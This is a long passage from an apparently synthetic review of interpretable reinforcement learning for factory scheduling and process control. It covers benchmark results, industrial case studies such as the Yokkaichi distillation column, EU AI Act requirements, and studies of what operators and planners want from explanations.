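Edits need care too. If an engineer changed the −1.84 to −1.00 to favour "most work remaining" in this one state, the first sum would rise to about 0.05 and the choice would flip, but so would the choice in many other states. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) describes a method that reruns the policy after each automatic edit and accepts the change only if a statistical test shows that performance is not meaningfully worse. The same check would work equally well for manual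 edits.

Hu and colleagues did not test whether people can read the programs, leaving that to future work. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to explain the program above. Its summary was that "most work remaining" applies when many operations are available and "resources are balanced". If "resources" means machines, this is backwards, because the weight on LD is positive and LD rises as machine loads become more uneven. A summary like this reintroduces the mismatch between explanation and behaviour that a readable policy was supposed to avoid.

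This lack of testing is common. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that user studies suggest some kinds of policy are easier to interpret than others, but that such studies are expensive.

### ProRL's benchmark results

Hu and colleagues measured how much longer each schedule was than the best one known for the same problem. A gap of 10% means that a schedule takes 110 hours when the best known one takes 100. The neural selector in the table is a network that chooses among the same five rules using the same five measures. CP-SAT, a general-purpose solver from Google, had an hour for each problem.

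| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Neural selector | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | CP-SAT, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.71% | 16.96% | 13.57% | 9.14% | 0.02% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.44% | 20.83% | 19.18% | 14.87% | 2.80% |
| 50 × 15 | 15.48% | 13.95% | 9.95% | 5.81% | 0.00% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.74% | 7.06% | 4.19% | 1.02% | 3.90% |

In all 16 main groups of problems, ProRL beat the single rules and the neural selector, even when it had only 100 episodes and the selector had 10,000. For 100 jobs on 20 machines, ProRL ran those 100 episodes in 49 seconds and came close to the result CP-SAT reached in an hour. With the full budget, which took about 22 minutes on average, ProRL beat CP-SAT on this largest group, but CP-SAT was clearly better on the other 15.

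The comparison with the neural selector is the best evidence here that a readable policy can beat an opaque one, because both had the same information and the same choices. But the selector received a reward only when a schedule was complete, which makes it hard for a network to learn which of its many choices helped. ProRL avoids this difficulty by scoring whole schedules, so its advantage may come from its search method rather than its readable form. The selector was also a weak baseline that sometimes did worse than the best single rule.

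ProRL's scores also come from programs trained separately for each problem, so they measure how well a program can fit a known set of jobs, but not how a program approved in March would handle orders that arrive in April. Retraining takes only minutes, so a plant could do it for every new set of jobs, but its engineers would have a new program to read each time.

### Evolving rules and equations

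Researchers were looking for readable policies long before ProRL, often with genetic programming, which evolves formulas. An evolved dispatching rule is a formula that gives each waiting job a number, and the machine takes the job with the lowest number. The algorithm starts with random formulas, tests each one in a simulator and discards the worst. It makes new formulas by exchanging parts between two good ones or by changing a part at random.

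One candidate for the milling machine might be

changeover time + processing time + (minutes until due ÷ 2)

This gives 110 for B and 100 for A, so A goes first. If a random change turns the 2 into a 4, B gets 65 and A gets 85, so B goes first. Under the original reward, running B first loses 120 points and running A first loses 140, so the new formula scores better on this case and is more likely to survive. The evolved formula looks like the rules planners already use, but such formulas tend to grow long unless the algorithm penalises length.

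Đurasević and Jakobović evolved dispatching rules in this way and studied how to select among them based on the problem's characteristics. Hu and colleagues drew on that work when they chose ProRL's measures.

The same idea works for controllers. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) describes a method that evolves short algebraic equations from recorded data, so training doesn't require trying new actions on the real plant. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) applies this method to a reactor that makes polymers.

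A newer approach uses a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent reads the simulator's source code, writes a control program and improves it using the results of test runs. An engineer can inspect every line of the program, but the method doesn't ensure that it is as short as ProRL's, and most operators don't read code.

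### The Trento scheduler at Adige

The most informative test with real staff took place at Adige, an Italian company that makes laser tube-cutting machines. *An intelligent Digital Twin based on machine learning for interpretable decision-making* describes six months of work there by Genetti, Scarton and colleagues. They built a digital twin, a simulation that takes its data from the real production system, and tried several opaque methods on it, including reinforcement learning with a neural network. The early results were promising, but the planners and the operations director were reluctant to rely on a system whose reasoning they couldn't see.

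The researchers, from the University of Trento, then switched to decision trees. Their system evolves a population of 20 trees over 100 generations. Evolution determines which tests a tree contains, and Q-learning sets the priority, from 1 to 10, that each leaf gives a customer order. The tests can use the machine type, the delivery date, the arrival dates of two bought-in components, and the number of orders left. Each tree's score is its makespan in the simulation. Every ten generations, a planner sees the two best trees and votes for one, which makes that tree more likely to be a parent of the next generation.

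On the 345 real orders, the best tree was small and tested only the delivery date, the arrival of one component and the machine type. Staff still found it hard to use. One called it "transparent in theory" but had to stop and translate the abbreviations. Another could see the rules but not why the model made a particular choice. Colleagues who read the same branch sometimes interpreted it differently.

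The researchers responded by adding descriptions of the tree from four language models. All five production experts they interviewed said the text helped them understand the tree faster, but these are opinions from a small group, and nobody checked whether the experts had understood it correctly. Three of the models described the tree as checking the machine type when the component does not arrive early, but the smallest model, Phi-3, got this backwards. Clearer labels, such as "delivery date" instead of "dd", would have solved part of the problem without risking such an error.

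Although the tree is readable, it also leaves some of the schedule unexplained. With 345 orders and ten priority levels, at least one level must hold 35 or more orders. The software uses random numbers to turn levels into a ranking, so chance may decide which of these orders comes first. A separate procedure then assigns assembly areas and workers, and the tree does not explain those choices either.

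Voting cut the number of simulations needed to reach a given makespan by up to 21%, although the improvement was statistically significant on only two of the five datasets. Planners can't yet edit a threshold or a branch themselves, even though this is one of the main advantages of a readable policy. Genetti and colleagues plan to add this feature. The company was still running preliminary tests, so there are no figures yet from live production.

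### Learning the settings of a recipe

Process plants can keep a readable structure they already have and use learning only to set its numbers. Many batch reactors follow an operation recipe, a list of steps such as "start the feed pump at rate 1, wait until the level reaches 2, then stop the pump". Experts usually set these numbers by trial and error. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) trained a policy to choose the numbers for a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor.

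The recipe has three phases and 14 numbers, including the slope of the feed ramp, the target temperature and the settings of a PID controller. The policy fills in the numbers one at a time. Once a phase has all its numbers, the simulated reactor runs that phase, and the policy then sets the numbers for the next phase based on the reactor's new state.

In tests on 50 batches, the learned recipes were on average more than an hour faster than a fixed recipe and broke no safety or quality limits. Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 policies to control the reactor directly, but only 58 finished every batch within five hours. The best of them was slower than the fixed recipe and broke a limit in 1.54% of the states it passed through.

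The recipe makes learning easier because the policy chooses 14 numbers per batch instead of the roughly 400 decisions that direct control requires. Operators can also read the next phase before it starts and compare it with what they would normally do. Plant experts can set a safe range for each number. However, a neural network still chooses the numbers, so an operator can read "ramp the feed at this rate" but can't see why the rate is higher than yesterday's. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise keep a trusted PID controller and use learning to support it.

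### Starting from a known control law

A network can also start out as an exact copy of a controller that engineers understand. For a process with a linear model, engineers can solve a model-predictive control problem in advance for every state. The solution divides the states into regions and gives each region a formula:

u = Kᵢθ + rᵢ

where u is the control action, θ holds the current measurements and targets, and Kᵢ and rᵢ are fixed numbers for region i. Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, build a network that reproduces these formulas exactly.

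Braniff and Tian then add layers that can learn corrections for the real, nonlinear process. At first these layers must output zero so that the network still matches the known controller, but they would not learn properly if all their weights were zero. Braniff and Tian therefore pair nodes with opposite random weights. If one node has a weight of 2 and its partner −2, an input of 5 gives 10 − 10 = 0. Once training moves the 2 to 2.1, the same input gives a correction of 0.5.

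This makes early training safer, because the policy starts from a sound controller instead of random actions. On a simulated pendulum and a safety-critical chemical reactor, the method clearly outperformed a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, especially when safety limits applied.

Starting from known formulas and adding learned corrections is a weaker way to make a controller readable. The formulas fully describe the controller only at the start, and the corrections come from an ordinary network. An engineer can still compare each action with what the original formula would have done and investigate when the two differ widely. Even the starting formulas may be hard to read, since Braniff and Tian have used networks of this kind for control laws with more than 2,000 regions.

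### Whether readability costs performance

Genetti and colleagues argue that their results challenge the idea of a trade-off between interpretability and performance. They base this on an earlier comparison, still under review when they wrote, in which evolved trees matched or beat several opaque methods, including a neural policy. The Adige experiments compare only trees evolved with and without votes. ProRL outperformed the neural selector, and the learned recipes outperformed direct control, which also suggests that interpretability need not reduce performance.

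However, *SMOSE*, a paper by Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues that shares an author with the Adige study, states that interpretable policies generally perform worse than opaque ones. Genetti (2025), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management*, describes a study which concluded that an interpretable model's weaker performance may be unacceptable where late deliveries are expensive. Some neural schedulers also did better than ProRL. One that samples and improves whole schedules had a gap of 6.5% on the 15 × 15 problems, compared with 9.14% for ProRL.

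The clearest measurement of how much performance a readable policy loses comes from wind power. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) compares policies for reducing imbalance costs, which a wind farm pays when its output differs from what it promised. In simulations with data from Norther, a Belgian offshore farm, a neural policy cut these costs by 93%, and a readable policy distilled from it cut them by 82%. The readable policy therefore left more than two and a half times as much of the costs in place (18% instead of 7%). It still beat an extracted decision tree and the price-threshold rule that the industry often uses.

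A proof by Hu and colleagues helps explain why the size of a program matters. For the best program with d levels of tests, the return falls short of the optimum by at most

(L_V + L_Q) ÷ (1 − γ) × cᵈ

where L_V and L_Q limit how sharply returns can change between similar states, γ is the discount factor, and c, a number below 1, describes how much each test narrows down the possible states. If c is 0.5, every extra level halves the possible loss, but it also gives people more to read. The optimum in this proof is the best possible choice among the five dispatching rules using the five measures. Schedules that no sequence of those rules can produce lie outside it, which is one reason why CP-SAT can do so much better.

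Readable policies have done best where the opaque alternative was difficult to train because rewards came late or hard limits ruled out many actions. In those cases, a fixed structure supplies knowledge that a network would have to learn. Where a network trains well, as at the wind farm, restricting the policy to a readable form can reduce performance considerably. An engineer can tell which case applies by running both kinds of policy on the same simulated shifts. The company can then decide whether being able to read and edit the rule is worth the difference in performance.

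## The case for relying on testing and limits instead of explanation

Operators already depend on controllers whose output they couldn't work out. A model-predictive controller may reset several valves every minute using a process model that an engineer fitted years ago. Operators accept its moves because engineers tested it on that plant, limited how far it can move each valve, and kept a switch that returns the valves to manual control. Learned policies could earn acceptance the same way. An operator would then need to know how well the policy has performed, what it cannot do and how to stop it, but not why it chose a particular setting.

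Testing also avoids the fidelity problem, because a record of 3,000 valve moves shows what the network itself did. But the record covers only the conditions that occurred during the test.

### Explanations that let people check the advice

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the advice, that is, check whether it is correct without solving the whole problem again. This gives a reason to expect little from most explanations of single decisions. Their example is a program that reports whether a maze has a way through. If it only answers "yes", the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can quickly check whether the line crosses a wall. Even a program that is often wrong is then useful, because the person catches its mistakes and solves only those mazes.

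They judge usefulness by whether the person and the program together do better than either does alone. They list 29 comparisons from published studies. In the five where the explanation let people verify the advice, the team always did better than either member alone. It did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. Twenty of those 24 comparisons used some form of feature attribution.

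The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already public when they did so. The tasks in those studies included predicting incomes and answering quiz questions, and none involved running a factory.

A harder version of the maze, in which the program has to identify the nearest of three exits, is closer to scheduling. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the path to the recommended exit won't help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three will. Similarly, the planner at the milling machine can check the policy's choice by adding up the minutes in timetables for both orders, but can't check it from SHAP scores. The argument therefore counts against attribution much more than against what-if comparisons. With ten jobs waiting, though, the planner can check that the policy's order beats one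 or two others, but not that it is the best of the 3.6 million possible orders.

When people can't verify a policy's advice, they have to rely on its record. Fok and Weld think people should be judged on whether they follow whichever party is more likely to be right, even if the advice turns out badly in that case. Someone who is right 60% of the time should follow a system that is right 99.999% of the time. But to do better than the system, a person has to know when its record doesn't apply and override it, as a photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow.

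Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions. They accept that explanations may help with debugging and audits, so an engineer who must approve a policy could still need them.

### From the simulator to the valve

Engineers can give a policy more control in stages, and each stage can expose faults that the previous one missed.

| Stage | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
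| Simulation | Engineers run the policy through simulated shifts, including sensor faults and bad weather | Errors in the simulator |
| Replay | The policy receives recorded plant data, and engineers compare its choices with what operators did | How the plant would have responded to different choices |
| Parallel running | The policy receives live data, and software records its choices without acting on them | The same, since operators still run the plant |
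| Advisory mode | Operators see each recommendation and enter the settings they accept | What happens when nobody filters the policy's moves |
| Closed loop | The policy acts directly, within limits | Conditions that have not yet occurred |

Parallel running, which engineers at the chipmaker Infineon have asked for, costs little and puts nothing at risk. Engineers learn the most from it when the policy and the operator disagree, because they can then ask the operator why.

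In closed loop, software can hold each action within a fixed range:

u = min(u_max, max(u_min, u_policy))

Here u_policy is the setting the policy outputs, u_min and u_max are the limits, and u is the setting the valve receives. If the limits are 30% and 60% and the policy outputs 72%, the valve opens to 60%. A second rule can limit the speed of change, for instance to two percentage points per step. The engineer doesn't have to understand the network to know that the valve will never open past 60%.

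A series of permitted moves can still do harm. A valve held at 60% for two hours may overfill a tank, so the plant also needs limits on the tank's level. An alarm can alert the operator at one level, and an interlock, which automatically blocks unsafe operation, can close the inlet at a higher level, regardless of the policy's output. *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, relates checks on AI to HAZOP and FMEA, established methods for working through what could go wrong in a plant. A team using these methods can examine what would happen if the policy sent the worst permitted setting, without knowing why it might do so.

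Limits also work for schedulers, but they can reduce performance. Suppose the shop adds a rule that no job may finish more than 20 minutes late if a different order would avoid it. At 10:00, running B first would make A 30 minutes late, so A must go first. Under the original reward, this loses 140 points instead of 120. But the planner gets an exact explanation, because the decision follows from a rule anyone can read.

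The last safeguard is to return to manual control or the previous controller. The milling machine could go back to the earliest-due-date rule until an engineer has looked at the policy.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented use of this approach is on a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan. The accounts come mainly from the plant's owner and from Yokogawa, which sells the controller, and both have an interest in reporting success.

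The column at the company's Yokkaichi plant separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. They adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes because conventional controllers had not handled the sudden cooling that rain or snow could cause. Control Global reports that ENEOS deliberately chose a task that still needed this much manual work and didn't change the loops that conventional controllers handled well.

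The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to JSR. Yokogawa built a simulator of the column and trained the policy in it with FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), by a Japanese government body called the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes the design at this stage. The team used a year of real plant data for testing and kept the policy's output within the equipment's safe operating range. An operator judged whether each suggested setting was appropriate.

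According to Yokogawa (2022), the team used past data to check whether control was stable and what the policy did when problems occurred. With live data, they also checked whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions. Control Global reports that the team went back to training if the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Operators then spent six months reviewing the policy's recommendations and typing the ones they accepted into the plant's control system.

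The policy began controlling the valves on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days (840 hours) with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the policy at any time.

After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for most of a year while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system and that steam use had fallen by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this figure refers only to the steam formerly used to maintain the liquid level, not to steam use across the whole plant. The announcement gives no tonnages, so outsiders cannot use it to check the saving.

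The length of a fault-free run limits how high the fault rate is likely to be. If a controller has a probability p of a fault each day, the chance of n days without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A clean run of 35 days therefore can't rule out a fault every 12 days at the usual 95% level. Four clean years lower that limit to one every 16 months, if the policy and the conditions stay the same. This is good evidence about everyday reliability but very weak evidence about an accident that might happen once in a thousand years, which is why the interlocks matter.

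It is also unclear how much of the record comes from a single policy. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa described being able to keep using the same model after changes to the plant as a benefit. A later customer story, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown.

Operators mainly saw the settings themselves. The 2022 announcement lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits but does not describe any explanation that operators received. During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff later told Yokogawa that operators had become comfortable with it and that people could learn from watching it.

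The case supports the view that operators can work with a policy without being given a reason for every move. It doesn't show that a plant can do without any explanation, because engineers had already sent back behaviour they found hard to explain. No one tested whether a short on-screen explanation would have prevented those phone calls.

This kind of introduction is slow. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), a Yokogawa consultant estimates that each project takes one to two years. That is reasonable for a column that will do the same job for decades. A job shop that retrains its scheduler every month for new products can't spend six months in advisory mode each time, so it would have to rely on automated simulation, replay and fixed limits.

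### Turning off what nobody can explain

Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, raises a practical objection in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* (2026). If people see something they can't explain, he says, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running. Ashcraft was talking about AI advisers, which only make recommendations, but his point seems to apply more strongly to a policy that moves the valves itself.

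If the operators at Yokkaichi had followed this rule strictly, they would have ended the 35-day run at the first surprising valve move. The rule is safe if manual control is safe, but it would also remove any policy that outperforms its operators by doing things they would not think of.

An unexpected valve move can have three causes: the policy has found a better setting, the policy is faulty, or something in the plant has failed and the policy is responding correctly. To decide whether to switch the policy off, the operator mainly needs to know whether it is faulty, and a reliable warning would be enough for that. The Liaison Council describes one such warning in a separate project by ENEOS Corporation and the software company Preferred Networks. Their system is meant to signal when the plant moves outside the conditions the system was trained on, and the developers must limit how often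 it wrongly classifies unfamiliar conditions as familiar.

A warning reliable enough to replace explanations is hard to build. A policy that acts every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 decisions a year. If the warning wrongly goes off on 1% of them, operators get about 350 false alarms a year. If the policy has one real fault that year, operators will probably have stopped paying attention to the warnings before it happens. Reducing false alarms to one a year would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.003%.

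When the plant has failed, the operator also needs a diagnosis. Ashcraft points out that a restricted heat exchanger, an instrument starting to plug and a change in the feed can all make a unit underperform, each with different consequences downstream. Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer quoted in the same article, compares two operators who worked with conventional advanced control on the same type of unit. When a belt broke on a cooling fan, one operator knew that the controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. He adjusted the controller to hold the feed steady during the repair, and the unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator had a feed cut and could say only that the controller had done it.

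This is an anecdote about two people, but it shows something that testing and an off switch don't provide. The first operator knew which measurement the controller was responding to and what it would do next, even though he didn't know its equations. A simple display could have given the second operator the same information.

Strobhar also warns that operators lose skill when automation runs the process, which weakens manual control as the last safeguard. In 2022 everyone on the Yokkaichi team knew how to run the two valves by hand. After years of automatic control, a new operator may never have done it, so the plant has to schedule practice to keep manual control a real option.

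A bad schedule is harder to notice than a bad valve setting. A policy that keeps making urgent jobs wait doesn't trip an interlock, so the shop learns of the problem from its customers. Regularly comparing the policy's schedules with those from a dispatching rule is therefore more useful to a planner than an alarm.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires both transparency and control for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be designed so that the companies using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Each system's instructions must cover its purpose, expected accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight.

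Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(4), they must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or override that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For a distillation column, a safe halt would normally mean handing the valves to a conventional controller, because freezing them in position could be dangerous.

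Neither article requires a stated reason for every decision. Limits and an off switch would do much to meet the rules on overriding and stopping, but a plant that gave operators no help in interpreting the settings would probably not comply.

Most factory schedulers are unlikely to be high-risk under EU AI rules. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes two categories of high-risk system. The first covers products under listed EU safety laws, and safety components of those products, where the law requires an outside body to assess them. The second covers listed uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A scheduler could also be in the second category if it assigned tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits.

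The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or quality control. The scheduler at the milling machine is such a system. But a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a learned controller on a reactor could qualify even if its purpose is to save energy. It would also have to meet the other conditions of one of the two routes, and an ordinary chemical plant is not on the list of critical infrastructure. If independent interlocks would catch any failure, the company could argue that the controller endangers nobody, though a regulator might disagree.

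The same amendment moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead write comparable requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should, in principle, no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

None of these high-risk obligations applies yet. Under Regulation 2026/1744, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components, instead of the general date of 2 August 2026. Private companies' systems already in service by the relevant start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so an engineer who later retrains a policy will have to judge whether retraining has changed the design significantly.

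## What operators, planners and engineers ask for and can use

Each of the five views assumes something about what people in plants want to know, but only a few researchers have gone into plants to ask. Most of them asked about systems that forecast a measurement or optimise a schedule, rather than learned policies. The interviews at Adige, where staff read an evolved decision tree, are a rare exception. Researchers have tested explanations of learned policies more often in laboratories, but usually with students or people recruited online, judging how a program drives a car or plays a video game.

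What people want and what they can use also need different measurements. Researchers usually measure what people want by asking them to rate explanations. One test of what they can use is forward simulatability, or how well a person who has seen the explanations can predict the system's next output. For the milling machine, a researcher could show the planner some decisions with their explanations, describe a new queue, and ask which job the policy will run first.

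### How pulp-mill operators look for a cause

Most of the evidence on operators comes from EXPLAIN, a European research project with 15 partners that ran from 2022 to 2025. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues first observed and interviewed ten control room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants, in hour-long sessions during shifts. The operators cook wood chips to remove lignin, which binds the fibres together. They try to keep the Kappa value, a measure of the lignin left in the pulp, close to a target such as 30.

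When Kappa drifts, the operators plot related variables on one graph and look back over as much as eight hours for something unusual. If they don't find a cause, they search the previous weeks, months or even year for a time when the same variables behaved similarly, and see which adjustments worked then. This resembles a what-if comparison, but it uses a real outcome from the plant's records instead of a simulated one. However, the wood or the equipment may have been different at the time.

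Zhang and colleagues built a prototype screen around this habit. A neural network forecasts Kappa, and the operator sees the forecast next to a target range of 27 to 32. The software searches the plant's history for similar situations in which Kappa stayed within the range, and shows the five closest. A bar chart shows how much weight the network gave each sensor, and the operator can plot any sensor's readings from a past case against the current ones.

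The researchers call the past cases counterfactual explanations but acknowledge that the cases don't show the smallest change that would bring Kappa back into range. If a past case differs from today's in six sensor readings, the operator still has to work out which ones mattered.

Five operators from one plant tried the screen in February 2024. They explored it, answered five factual questions with a facilitator's help, investigated a problem in the forecast and filled in a questionnaire. Four of the five said that the past cases and the feature importance chart together best helped them understand the network's predictions. Three said the past cases alone best helped them decide what to adjust, and one said both did.

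On a seven-point scale, all five operators rated their understanding of feature importance a 6, and four gave the past cases a 6. These are self-ratings, and some operators relied mainly on the historical comparison when they worked on the problem. The screen also showed some sensors with the wrong descriptions, an error the researchers found too late to fix. The operators' interest in past cases is still believable, because the earlier observations showed them searching for such cases unprompted.

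### What operators made of feature importance

An earlier EXPLAIN dashboard explained its forecasts mainly through feature importance. It showed a forecast, the accuracy of past forecasts, a matrix of sensor importance and the sensor readings. The researchers tested it with 14 control room operators, six from pulp production and eight from a copper mine. At the mine, the network forecast the results of flotation, which separates copper minerals from crushed ore. The sessions took place outside the control room for safety reasons.

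*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the forward simulatability test. The researcher covered the forecast, left the explanations visible, and asked the operator to point to where the forecast would go. Only four of the 13 operators in the reported results used the explanations to do this. The others looked at the sensors they normally check and predicted the process themselves.

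This was sensible, since predicting the process is the operators' job. It also exposes a weakness in the test, because when the network is accurate, an operator who ignores the explanations and correctly predicts the process will also predict the network's forecast. Brorsson and colleagues recommend including forecasts that turned out wrong, so that predicting the network can be distinguished from predicting the process. They report how the operators made their predictions but not how close the predictions were, so the test shows that most operators didn't use the explanations but doesn't establish that they were unable to.

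In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) interviewed the same operators and found that most didn't understand the importance matrix at first glance. Those who knew less about AI often took an important sensor to be a cause of the forecast change, and some operators were confused that Kappa itself was important for forecasting Kappa. The current value helps a network make the forecast because Kappa will probably be close to it in an hour, but it isn't a cause that an operator can adjust.

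Attribution scores for a policy could lead to the same mistake. A high score for air pressure shows only that the pressure reading influenced the compressor controller's choice, but an operator might conclude that raising the pressure would save energy.

Most of the operators also thought that the model adjusted the important inputs itself to improve the result, and a few thought it could act directly on the process. They were used to automatic control functions and wrongly assumed that this was another one. A learned controller in closed loop does act directly on the process, so a screen needs to show whether the system is forecasting, recommending or controlling the process.

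Operators also had trouble with the display of past accuracy. Some read its bands as limits that copper recovery or Kappa should stay within, and operators generally didn't use it to judge the forecast, even after a facilitator had explained the display.

The matrix was useful only for guiding operators to the sensors worth opening first, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone is not enough. Part of the problem was the choice of sensors. All eight flotation operators had trouble finding what they needed in the prediction test, and follow-up questions showed that the screen lacked sensors they normally consult. Adding those sensors might have helped more than changing the type of explanation.

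### The what-if graph that operators designed

In a separate EXPLAIN study, *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) wanted operators to give feedback on the forecasting model so that its developers could improve it. They interviewed five pulp-mill operators, held design workshops with six and tested the resulting prototype with three others.

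The workshop participants doubted they would keep rating forecasts for long. One said, "This type of feedback is only useful for the AI." They preferred a graph that would help them during the shift. An operator can drag items onto the forecast, either a planned action, such as a change in the H-factor (which combines cooking time and temperature), or an outside influence, such as wet wood chips. The graph then shows how the forecast would change, and the developers learn of a factor the model had not taken into account.

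The three operators in the final test each had at least seven years' experience and had not taken part in the earlier stages. They spent an average of 45 minutes working through scenarios from their control room and were positive about the graph. One said that "today we guess a lot" about what an adjustment will do.

This supports the case for what-if explanations, because operators came up with one when the researchers had asked them about something else. However, the study measured operators' impressions of a prototype, not the accuracy of its answers. Correct what-if answers may be hard to get from a forecasting model. If operators usually raised the H-factor when Kappa was too high, a model trained on those records may associate a high H-factor with high Kappa, even though raising the H-factor, by cooking longer or hotter, lowers Kappa. A simulator that represents the cooking itself avoids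 this mistake.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, the EXPLAIN Project's summary guidebook, reports similar reactions to a later flotation dashboard. Operators found an overview of the sensors more useful than a list of alternative models. They valued past cases, but the prototype drew the old curves over the current ones, which could be confusing. The guidebook also warns that operators often don't separate a model from its explanation. A low rating for an explanation may therefore be a complaint about a bad forecast.

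### What production planners want from a scheduler

Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, gave a 31-item questionnaire to all 11 production planners at the German sites of a large manufacturer. The company plans to replace its simple planning algorithm, whose schedules need manual changes every day, with a better optimiser that will search for good schedules instead of learning a policy.

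The questionnaire covered two tasks, repairing a schedule when a parts delivery arrives late and planning the daily job order. For the repair task, six planners said they would not trust a new schedule without additional information, and eight said the same for daily planning.

| Question | Answers from the 11 planners |
|---|---|
| Form of the explanation (several answers allowed) | tables 8, bullet points 5, graphs 2 |
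| What to explain about a schedule (several allowed) | why it breaks a constraint 8, the constraints themselves 5, the assumptions behind it 4 |
| Which schedules to show (several allowed) | the best three 7, a set that varies by product type 3, only the best 2, all 2 |
| Length of the information about the search | a tooltip 9, half a page 2 |

Eight planners also wanted a detailed description of the algorithms, which would be too long for a tooltip. Planners could have both if they read the description once, during training, and saw only the short text each day. One planner suggested that the software log a full account of each search without displaying it.

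What-if comparisons suit users who want to know why a schedule breaks a constraint. The answer can fit in a tooltip, such as "A is 30 minutes late because running it first would add 40 minutes of machine time."

Some of the questionnaire answers suggest that a good record alone would not be enough for planners to trust a system. When asked whether they would trust the system to repair schedules well if it had done so in the past, no planner gave an unconditional yes. One said no, three wanted it to keep describing its solutions, and seven wanted both those descriptions and an account of how it had found the solutions. But the planners were predicting their reactions to a system they had not used. At Yokkaichi, operators became comfortable with a learned controller after months of watching it, although they mostly saw only its settings.

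Heider and colleagues judged SHAP too difficult for these planners without extensive training, based on limited pilot testing. They did not ask the 11 planners to read a SHAP chart. Before the study, they also asked data scientists on the project to predict the planners' responses. The predictions were good, even though the data scientists themselves would have preferred statistical assurances. Developers who have worked with a planning team for years may therefore know its needs fairly well.

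### Explaining a shift schedule to the people on it

Schedules also affect people who neither make nor approve them. Haid, Tran and Fottner (2025), in *Explainability in AI-Based Scheduling*, studied an optimiser that assigns workers to shifts according to their qualifications and preferences. They first tried to explain the solver's steps, but gave up because the steps were too complicated for lay people. They then built a website with four sections: an illustrated introduction, what-if scenarios, a game in which the user makes a small schedule by hand, and a classroom with common questions and a quiz.

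Thirty-four people completed an online survey as they went through the site, though they only partly represented the production workers who would use it. Roughly a third of participants chose each of the first three sections as the most helpful, while only 9% chose the classroom. Among explanation styles, 47% found visualisations most useful, 26% interactive explanations, 15% text and 12% contrastive explanations.

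The low figure for contrastive explanations doesn't mean much, because the styles overlap. The what-if section let people change a worker's availability and compare two schedules side by side. It was therefore visual, interactive and contrastive, and someone who liked it could have chosen any of those three styles.

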